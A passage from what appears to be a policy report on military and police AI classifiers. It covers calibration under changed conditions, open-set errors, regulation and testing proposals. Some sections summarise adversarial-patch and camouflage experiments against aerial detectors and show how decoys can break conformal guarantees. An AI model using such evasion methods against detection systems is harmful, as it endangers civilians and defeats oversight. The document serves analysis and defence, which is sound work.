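A buyer could not have avoided the problem by choosing the model with the best calibration on clean images, because the 16 models' ranking on those images had almost no relation to their ranking under level 3 cloud (a correlation of 0.07). Buyers seldom have even the calibration figures for clean images. Lehmann and colleagues checked 152 papers introducing models of this kind and found none that reported a calibration measure.

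These results probably overstate what happens in ordinary use, because the damage to the images was simulated and often extreme. Lehmann and colleagues cite EarthShift, a benchmark with real changes of region, sensor and date, on which accuracy fell by only about 15–20%. EarthShift did not measure confidence. The four datasets also mostly test recognition of land and scene types, a different task from finding military vehicles.

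Some detectors are better calibrated in bad weather than others. *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026) tested detectors for self-driving cars. The expected calibration error (ECE) of one detector, Faster R-CNN, rose from 0.20 in clear weather to 0.28 in rain. The YOLO detectors, a faster family, had low errors in all conditions.

Even a perfectly calibrated detector would miss many objects in fog. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) concludes from two earlier studies that changed conditions hurt detectors mainly by making them miss objects, and that recalibration can correct their confidence even as their accuracy falls. When bad weather cut Maven's success rate below 30%, better calibration might have lowered the confidence scores on its display, but it would not have helped the system detect the vehicles it missed.

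### New places and sensors

Radar avoids some of these problems because it works at night and through cloud. *ATRNet-STAR* (2025) introduced a large set of radar images of 40 types of civilian vehicle, taken from drones over cities, factories, woodland, sand and bare soil. The table gives the accuracy of SARATR-X, the model that did best when the training and test images came from the same mixture of conditions.

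| Difference between training and test images | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 96.4% |
| New radar band | 89.2% |
| New polarisation of the radar waves | 84.6% |
| Steeper viewing angles | 39.9% |
| Vehicles facing in new directions | 26.4% |
| From open ground to cities, factories and woodland | 19.5% |

The model did fairly well with a new sensor setting but badly in new surroundings. In woodland its accuracy was 2.7%, about the same as random guessing among 40 types. It had fewer training images in the lower rows than in the first, but this explains little of the fall, since the radar band test also used a much smaller training set. Another model, HDANet, was seven points less accurate in the first test but did best in new surroundings, at 33.6%.

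*ATRNet-STAR* measured accuracy but not confidence. If SARATR-X's confidence in new surroundings had matched its usual accuracy, that confidence would have exceeded its actual accuracy there by about 0.77.

These figures also cast doubt on MSTAR, a benchmark of radar images of military vehicles from the 1990s. Models score nearly 99% on its basic test, but its images show vehicles on flat, open grass. Vehicles that an opponent has parked under trees are much harder to classify.

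### Objects that are not on the list

An ordinary classifier has to divide its confidence among the categories it knows. If it has learned only launchers, tanks and lorries, it will classify a combine harvester as one of the three. *OSAD* (2024), a paper on finding aircraft in radar images, cites earlier work in which most detectors were overconfident when they mistook unknown objects for known ones.

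Researchers test for this by leaving some categories out of the training data. *A Global Model Approach to Robust Few-Shot SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2023) repeatedly chose seven of MSTAR's ten vehicle types at random, trained a classifier on them and used the other three as unknowns. The usual defence is a threshold below which the system rejects an object as unknown. But *Adaptive Residual Transformation for Enhanced Feature-Based OOD Detection in SAR Imagery* (2024) reports that such a threshold becomes less accurate as more new kinds of target appear.

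Unknown objects that resemble known ones are the hardest to reject. In a test on bird photographs, *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns* (2026) found that a classifier accepted 16% of unknown birds as known species, and 44% of those to which it gave a confidence of at least 0.9. A targeting classifier could similarly mistake a grain lorry for a launcher with high confidence, and a reviewer who checked only low-confidence detections would miss the error.

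*Hyperbolic Geometry for Open-World Object Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery* (2026) describes a method that found more unknown objects in overhead images than an earlier method did, and less often gave them a known label. For radar, though, *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) still lists recognizing unknown targets as future work.

Conformal prediction does not solve this problem, because it builds its sets from the same list of categories. If the right label isn't on the list, no set can contain it. Some versions can return an empty set, which would be a useful warning, but they aren't guaranteed to do so for an unknown object.

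### Camouflage and printed patterns

Tests with real camouflage are physical, meaning that a camera photographs an altered object. In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on 360 pictures of uncovered vehicles of 15 types. They also collected 303 photographs of military vehicles under foliage, netting or multi-spectral camouflage, which also works against sensors other than ordinary cameras. They scored the detector with mean average precision, a scale from 0 to 100 that rewards finding objects, naming them correctly and drawing boxes accurately around them.

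| Test images | Trained on uncovered vehicles | After adding AI-generated camouflage |
|---|---|---|
| Uncovered | 86.6 | 87.7 |
| All camouflage | 56.8 | 69.9 |
| Foliage | 54.1 | 74.2 |
| Netting | 60.4 | 74.8 |
| Multi-spectral | 75.4 | 70.9 |

The generated training images recovered nearly half of the loss without harming performance on uncovered vehicles. They did not help with multi-spectral camouflage, which the image generator reproduced poorly. Training on crude images with black bars drawn across the vehicles raised the overall camouflage score to 62.6, so part of the benefit came simply from seeing partly hidden vehicles in training.

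The photographs were close-ups from the ground, and most of the vehicles were still plainly visible. The detector's main difficulty was telling similar types apart. The experiment did not test satellite images, in which camouflage might hide the vehicle altogether.

Adversarial patterns are designed to mislead a particular detector, and they may look like meaningless decoration to a person. Researchers often test them digitally, by adding them to an image file. In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) compared digital tests with physical ones, in which they printed the patterns, placed them outdoors and photographed them from above. The most effective arrangement in the digital test cut the detector's score for cars by 86%. A different arrangement worked best in the physical test, where it cut the score by 66–80%. Digital tests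 can therefore mislead people about which attack to prepare for.

Whether such a car disappears from the display depends on the threshold. A car that normally scored 0.9 would score between 0.18 and 0.31. A threshold of 0.5 would hide it, while one of 0.15 would keep it but also let through many more false alarms. Woo and Lee had full access to the detector while designing the patterns, and an enemy usually would not.

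An attack of this kind also defeats human review. *Adversarial Patch Camouflage against Aerial Detection* (2020) points out that an object the software does not detect never reaches the operator. But in a digital test, *The Weaknesses of Adversarial Camouflage in Overhead Imagery* (2022) found that the patterns that hid vehicles best were themselves easier for a second detector to find.

Defences need tests that count both missed objects and false alarms. *ARMOR* (2026), which presents a training method for aerial detectors, measures success mainly by how much confidence the detector keeps when a car carries an adversarial pattern. A detector could do well on that measure by being more confident about everything, so the paper also reports average precision, which false alarms would lower.

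These experiments tested ways of hiding real vehicles. None tested decoys, which cause a classifier to detect a vehicle where there is none, although armies have used decoys for far longer than adversarial patterns.

### DARPA's robustness programmes

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has paid for work on deceived classifiers since at least 2019. DARPA (2019) said at the launch of its GARD programme that existing defences protected only against specific attacks known in advance. GARD developed Armory, a testbed that DARPA (2021) said could repeat tests of a defence under a range of attacks. DefenseScoop (2024) reported in March that the agency had passed GARD's defensive tools to the Pentagon's chief AI office.

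DARPA began its next programme, SABER, by acknowledging that laboratory results are of little use for predicting what happens in combat. According to DARPA's *Sharpening AI Warfighting Advantage on the Battlefield* (2025), researchers had mostly demonstrated attacks under controlled conditions, with access to the inner workings of the AI. DARPA's description of the programme says that nobody has practically demonstrated these attacks in operational settings and that the risks to battlefield systems "remain largely unknown".

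This leaves open whether the attacks are a serious danger in war. Rain, distance and a second sensor might defeat most of them, or a capable enemy might combine several attacks. SABER is meant to settle this by forming a team to attack AI systems under more realistic conditions. Its test systems are a ground vehicle with colour cameras and laser sensors, and a drone with colour and thermal cameras. According to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), the team must consider effects on several sensors and will receive varying amounts of information about the systems. That should make the results more informative than those of another digital test against a single camera.

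### How an opponent can break a guarantee

The conformal guarantee requires new cases to be exchangeable with the calibration cases, meaning that if the two were shuffled together, no one could pick out the new ones better than chance. A new case is then equally likely to fall anywhere in a ranking of all the cases by how surprising they are. It therefore has about a 10% chance of being among the most surprising tenth, which gives the 90% figure.

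An opponent can deliberately make the new cases different from the old ones. Suppose that 100 objects score 0.9 and 90 of them are launchers, so the score is well calibrated. The opponent then sets out 90 decoys that look like launchers from above. If the decoys also score 0.9, only 47% of the 190 objects with that score are launchers. The software has not changed, and no adjustment based on the old images could have corrected for the decoys.

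*Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025) notes that researchers have developed versions of conformal prediction that remain valid under attack or changed conditions. These versions generally have to assume a limit on how much the images can change. That assumption may be reasonable for dirt on a camera lens, but an opponent can choose a change that exceeds the limit.

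Frequent recalibration would help if true labels arrived quickly. Shafer and Vovk describe a setting in which each true label arrives before the next prediction. In targeting, the label may never arrive, or it may arrive weeks after a strike, when the opponent may have changed methods again.

### Averages and wrong labels

Good calibration across a whole population can hide serious errors in part of it. In this invented example, a detector gives 1,000 vehicles a score of 0.9.

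| Surroundings | Detections | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open desert | 900 | 855 | 95% |
| Woodland | 100 | 45 | 45% |
| Total | 1,000 | 900 | 90% |

The overall gap is zero, but more than half of the woodland detections are wrong. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a review of detectors in unfamiliar conditions, says that calibration errors can vary by category, object size or region. An army could calibrate the detector separately for desert and woodland if it had labelled images of both, but someone would first have to suspect that terrain affected calibration.

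The conformal guarantee also holds only on average across all cases, unless users calibrate each group separately. If one vehicle in 200 is an ambulance, a system could omit "ambulance" from the label set for every ambulance, and its sets could still contain the right label for more than 99% of vehicles. A commander who read "99% guaranteed" might reasonably believe the guarantee applied to ambulances.

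Calibration can't correct a wrong label either, such as the outdated entry for the Minab school, because it compares the classifier's answers with the recorded labels. A conformal set with a 90% target contains the *recorded* label 90% of the time. If 5% of the records are wrong, the set could contain the true label as little as 85% of the time. For buildings whose use has changed since someone last checked, that figure could be close to zero.

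### The same limits in language models

Large language models' confidence in their answers also becomes less reliable when questions differ from those used in training. *CALIBER* (2026) trained models to state their confidence before and after reasoning through mathematics problems, then tested them on science and general knowledge questions. The training improved calibration on two of the new question sets, but errors remained, and the paper calls calibration on unfamiliar questions a continuing challenge.

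Some remedies work on both language models and image classifiers. *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (2026) tested one method on a language model given new question sets and on image classifiers given increasingly damaged pictures. In the image tests, the method produced lower calibration errors than most of the alternatives at every level of damage. Because it acts during training, it may succeed where rescaling the scores afterwards failed for Lehmann and colleagues. It still needs testing on aerial images, since the pictures in these tests were small, everyday ones.

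It is harder to state an error rate for a language model's report than for a classifier's label. Conformal prediction can check each of 40 vehicle types in turn, but a paragraph about a target has countless possible wordings and may mix true and false statements. Language models can, though, express doubt about a particular claim and name the evidence that would settle it, which an image classifier can't do. Neither ability helps if the records are wrong and the model has no other source.

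## Rules and proposals for testing these systems

Few existing rules require anyone to test a classifier that only recommends a target or a suspect. American policy on military autonomy was written for weapons, the laws of war put duties on the people who attack, and the European Union's AI law exempts armed forces.

### The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons

The main American policy is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, first issued in 2012 and updated in January 2023. On 5 June 2026 the White House ordered another update within 90 days and a review every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The deadline passed in early September, but no revised version seems to be public, so the 2023 text is still the one to use.

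The directive classifies weapons by who selects the target. An autonomous weapon can select and engage targets without further intervention once someone has activated it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. Both must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* notes that this phrase has no agreed definition. American diplomats said in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level depends on the situation.

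The directive requires developers to test a weapon in realistic conditions, against opponents who adapt and use countermeasures, and to test it again after significant changes. Operators must be able to understand its controls. Senior officials must also approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. The directive does not ban any type of weapon, although Lawfare reports a widespread misperception that it does. The deputy defence secretary can waive most of the senior review in cases of urgent military need, and a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to go through it. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the department for keeping such waivers in the revised text.

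It is unclear whether the directive covers decision-support software. It does cover a detector built into an armed drone, because its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes one that points out possible targets to its operator. If the same detector runs at a headquarters and adds its findings to a target list, lawyers could argue that it is part of the equipment of whichever weapon receives the target. This reading is strained for software that serves dozens of weapons and also helps write intelligence reports. Just Security finds it unclear where AI that proposes courses of action would fit. CSIS argues that software that combines sensor data and selects targets should count as a weapon system in its own right.

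That change would apply the directive's testing rules to systems like Maven. They still would not need senior review, because semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from it, and software that needs a person to approve each nomination would presumably count as semi-autonomous.

Congress may go further with a defence bill that a Senate committee approved in June, which Liang (2026) describes in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The bill would require systems to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection, and would create a repository of failures and near misses. Such records could have shown whether AI contributed to the strike that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi in Iraq. The bill would also give the Pentagon's operational testing office more work, in the same year that the Pentagon proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds. The House version left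 more to the Pentagon's discretion, and Liang considered it uncertain whether the Senate text would become law.

### The duty to verify a target

The laws of war apply whatever software an army uses. Article 57 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. They must also cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective. The United States and Israel have not joined the protocol, but the ICRC regards the duty to verify as customary law, which binds all states. In 2023, after the dispute over SKYNET, the Pentagon revised its law of war manual to instruct commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise.

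The duty depends on what is feasible, which usually means what is practically possible in the circumstances, including military ones, and it does not specify an error rate. A commander under rocket fire may have to act on one blurred image. It is much harder to argue that a fuller check was impossible for a building that will still be there the next day, or for a junior militant whom officers approved as a target after listening for a male voice.

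Software can make careful checking less feasible or more feasible. By producing more nominations, it leaves analysts less time for each one, and a commander might then claim that careful checking was impossible, even though the commander chose that pace. Software can also make a check so easy that there is no excuse for skipping it. If a program can compare old and new images of every listed building overnight, failing to run it looks like a failure to take feasible precautions.

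The protocol separately requires states to review whether new weapons, means and methods of warfare are lawful. Governments and lawyers disagree about whether this requirement covers software that only makes recommendations.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

The AI Act regulates recommendations in much more detail, but it exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The Act therefore does not cover an army's target detector. If the army lent a face matcher to the police, the Act would apply to the police's use of it.

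Since February 2025, Article 5 has banned police from using live facial recognition in public places, with exceptions for three purposes:

- finding missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation
- preventing an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack
- finding suspects in listed serious crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years

National law must allow the use, and a court or independent authority must normally approve it in advance. In an emergency, police can start without approval but must request it within 24 hours. They may use the system only to confirm the identity of people they are specifically looking for. London's practice of scanning crowds for thousands of people wanted for many kinds of offence would be hard to fit within these limits.

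The EU AI Act allows searching a database for a face after the event but classes it as "high-risk", which brings further duties. Under Article 14, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for policing, migration and border control if they consider two checks disproportionate. These uses include many of the cases in which a false match does the most harm.

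The EU AI Act requires at least two people to separately verify a match from a remote biometric identification system, but it does not require them to use separate evidence. This check might not have prevented the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams, because the analyst and the supervisor in his case relied on the same poor image.

Article 14 also requires the provider of a high-risk system to enable its human overseers to stay aware of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe this is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias. They see a mismatch because the duty falls on the provider, but the bias arises in the office that uses the system, where someone else sets the workload and incentives. The duty is also hard to enforce, because proving that a reviewer relied too much on a system usually requires knowing the right answer. Planting known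 errors would partly solve that problem. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the technical standards under the Act should refer to current research on how people work with AI.

Police forces do not have to comply with these high-risk duties yet. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems such as face matchers, and to August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026). The ban on live facial recognition still applies.

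### The United Nations talks

The UN talks on autonomous weapons have not filled the gap for armed forces. A group of government experts has worked on the subject for about a decade, but by July 2026 it had only a draft text. Just Security gives disagreement over definitions as a main reason there are no binding rules. The Cove, an Australian Army website, mentions a joint statement to the group in September 2025, in which 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft.

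The draft describes an autonomous weapon as one that can identify or select a target and engage it without human intervention. A classifier that adds a name to a list for an officer to approve does not fit that description, so a treaty based on the draft would probably not cover Lavender as the Israeli officers described it. A separate UN General Assembly discussion of military AI includes decision support, but it has mainly collected governments' views.

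### A fictional targeting programme

Where a rule does apply, somebody has to turn it into steps for the office that buys the software. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, published in June 2026, examined this using a fictional programme called Targeting AI, which combines images, radar and signals intelligence to recommend targets and leaves the final decision to a person. The study took the programme through the planning phase of the Pentagon's software purchasing process and rated the guidance on five concerns. "Explicit" meant the guidance gave a direct instruction, and "partial" meant it was relevant but too vague to apply consistently.

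| Concern | Rating | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Explicit | AI-specific advice is in separate documents that an office could overlook |
| Data | Partial | No minimum standard for the quality or origin of labels |
| Security and traceability | Partial | No required record linking each release to its data and model |
| Maintenance | Partial | No set drop in performance that triggers retraining or new approval |
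| Human oversight | Partial | No required oversight plan or review before development |

For comparison, the study put a conventional flight-planning program through the same process and found the guidance generally adequate for it. A mission planner can check a route against the known fuel, weight and weather. Someone reviewing a target recommendation also has to recognise when the system is outside the conditions it was built for, and needs the authority to overrule it.

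The study's weakness is that one person assigned all the ratings, and he rated documents, not real programmes. An experienced office might fill the gaps without being told to, but there is some evidence that this does not always happen. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) describes an October report by a congressional watchdog, in which officials said that the Pentagon's AI projects do not always closely follow its own guidelines. The projects surveyed included target recognition.

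The study recommends a separate branch of the purchasing process for AI. Programmes in that branch would have to document their training data, define in advance what would trigger retraining or a return to an earlier version, and plan for human oversight.

### Alignment as a test of readiness

The Pentagon rates new technology from 1, when researchers have observed the basic principles, to 9, when the system has worked in operations. Browne and Bailey (2025), in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, argue that this scale misses the ways AI fails. A detector can reach level 7, when a prototype has been demonstrated in an operational environment, and still fail on images unlike its training data. Browne and Bailey propose five further requirements: alignment, test evidence that justifies confidence, governance, suitable data, and users ready to work with the system.

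In one proposal, alignment means consistency with the goals, ethical limits and rules of engagement that commanders set. Testers would look for scenarios that provoke a forbidden output, such as a target in a no-strike zone. The system might pass if extensive testing produced no violations.

A classifier has no goals of its own, so testing it with scenarios mostly checks whether its task was specified correctly. This could find errors that an accuracy test would miss. In a scenario based on the laws of war, flagging a civil defence worker would count as a violation even if the training labels treated such workers as militants, as reportedly happened with Lavender.

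Browne and Bailey accept that complete assurance is impossible and that deciding what is "aligned enough" is partly a value judgement. Even if a system commits no violations in *n* independent scenarios, its true violation rate could be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. After 300 scenarios without a violation, that limit is 1%, or ten forbidden nominations in 1,000. The estimate holds only if the scenarios resemble the cases the system will meet.

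### The case for established safety engineering

A more basic objection is that alignment is the wrong thing to test. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue that AI companies have replaced the established meaning of safety with alignment and general tests of capability. To a safety engineer, a system is safe when the remaining risk of harm is tolerable for a particular use. Alignment concerns whether the system pursues the intended goal, not what could go wrong along the way. They mainly criticize companies that build foundation models, but the objection applies equally to an alignment test for classifiers.

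In their account, elected representatives, regulators and the public should first decide how much risk is tolerable. Engineers can measure risks but should not decide how many deaths are acceptable. The developer then has to present a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system keeps risk within that limit for a specific use in a defined environment.

A Safety Integrity Level can express such a limit by setting how often a protective function may fail when needed. The last column gives the number of failure-free trials needed to show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below the upper limit.

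| Level | Permitted failures | Failure-free trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–10% | about 30 |
| 2 | 0.1–1% | about 300 |
| 3 | 0.01–0.1% | about 3,000 |
| 4 | 0.001–0.01% | about 30,000 |

Suppose an army relied on a detector to warn of bystanders near a target. At the 60% success rate reported for Maven's object detection in 2024, the detector would fail to detect four in ten bystanders, which falls far short of even the lowest level. The engineers' approach has the advantage that a system can clearly fail it, whereas "extensive testing" leaves the army to decide how much testing is enough.

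One reply draws on Browne and Bailey, who argue that mechanical systems usually fail in predictable and repeatable ways, while AI can fail in conditions that nobody thought to test. Three thousand successful trials in a desert are therefore weak evidence that an AI system will work in a jungle. A numerical limit is also of little use for suspicion scores if nobody can establish which flagged people were innocent.

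The two sides also disagree about whether human performance is a fair comparison. Khlaaf and Myers West reject human performance as a measure of acceptable risk because AI fails differently from people and less predictably. That is a good reason not to approve a detector merely because it matches the average analyst. But a commander who must choose between a detector and a tired analyst still needs to know which misses more bystanders.

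Khlaaf and Myers West say at one point that safety includes harm caused by what a system is intended to do, and at another that it concerns failures to carry out that intent and "not the intent itself". On the second reading, the Xinjiang platform could pass a safety-case review if it reliably flagged the people the authorities wanted it to flag. It could also pass an alignment test if the authorities wrote the scenarios. With either method, someone outside the operator's control must decide which outcomes count as harm.

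For a narrow classifier, the two approaches are easier to combine than the dispute suggests. Scenarios based on the rules of engagement can help identify hazards, and safety engineers can then set a limit for each one.

### Oversight triggered by what a system does

Both kinds of test help only if systems are required to undergo them. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) proposes closer oversight for any military system that meets two conditions. First, the system must depend on machine learning to work, and the machine learning must bring risks such as misidentifying targets or performing worse in unfamiliar places. Second, the system must contribute to decisions or advice about lethal force, "with or without human oversight".

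Under the second condition, a person's approval would no longer keep a system out of scope. The paper's examples include Lavender and Project Maven. Systems on such a list would need benchmarks for their particular task, tests under changed conditions, audits of their failures and monitoring after deployment. A voluntary group of states would agree on the standards and keep revising them, and each government would test its own systems to avoid revealing secrets.

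Supporters of existing policy reply that military AI is an extension of older automation, which testing, operator training and sound design already address. The Pentagon could apply those methods to targeting software by extending Directive 3000.09, without waiting for an international body. Simmons-Edler and colleagues answer that the directive has no measure of adequate human judgement and does not define how large an update must be before a model needs another review. The Pentagon could close both gaps in a revision.

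The first condition seems to be the weaker part of the proposal, because it depends partly on how engineers built a system and not only on what it does. It would exclude a fixed points system like the one used in Xinjiang if an army used it to choose targets, although that system could be just as wrong as a neural network. It would also exclude an old database that listed a school as a naval building. Without the first condition, the proposal would cover both, along with nearly every other tool that targeting staff use. A regulator could manage the larger number of tools by requiring more testing where a mistake could do more harm.

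### One detector under three approaches

A hypothetical detector searches satellite images for missile launchers and adds what it flags to a queue of proposed targets. It finds 90% of launchers and wrongly flags 1% of other vehicles. Human reviewers approve every real launcher in the queue, but also one in ten of the wrong flags. One of those is a grain lorry, and a missile kills its driver.

None of the three papers discusses this case, so the table applies their general principles to it.

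| | Alignment readiness | Behaviour trigger | Safety engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before use | Scenarios with no forbidden nominations, representative training data, trained reviewers | Error rates in each terrain and season, and against camouflage | A limit on wrongly approved vehicles, and proof that detector and reviewers together meet it |
| During use | Logs of outputs and anomalies, checks that reviewers still catch errors | Regular accuracy samples, new tests after updates | A count of errors against the limit, evidence that conditions still match those in the safety case |
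| After the error | A reassessment against all five requirements | A failure audit that leads to new tests for similar systems | The cause traced through the whole chain, and a corrected safety case |

The army needs to choose its limits carefully before use, because a low rate of approving civilian vehicles can still produce many wrong targets. Together, the detector and its reviewers approve one civilian vehicle in 1,000. In the quiet province described in the first section, with ten launchers among 10,000 vehicles, they would approve about ten civilian vehicles and nine launchers, so more than half of the approved targets would be wrong. The army would therefore also need to limit the share of approved targets that are wrong, and check that share separately in each area.

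While the detector is in use, someone has to examine a sample of the images in which it found nothing, because reviewers never see the launchers it misses. Checking a sample of the flags that reviewers rejected would show whether they were also discarding real launchers.

After the strike, investigators would need the image and its date, the model version, the score, the threshold and a record of what the reviewer looked at. Without these, they could not tell which part of the chain had failed. The duty to verify targets also raises the question of whether the reviewer could feasibly have found out that the vehicle was a lorry. The reviewer probably could have if a newer image was available and showed it unloading grain.

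All of this depends on somebody noticing that the vehicle was a lorry, which is less likely in a military that has cut the staff who work on civilian harm, as the Pentagon has. If the army records the lorry as a destroyed launcher, the strike will count as a success, and the image may go back into the training data as a correct example.
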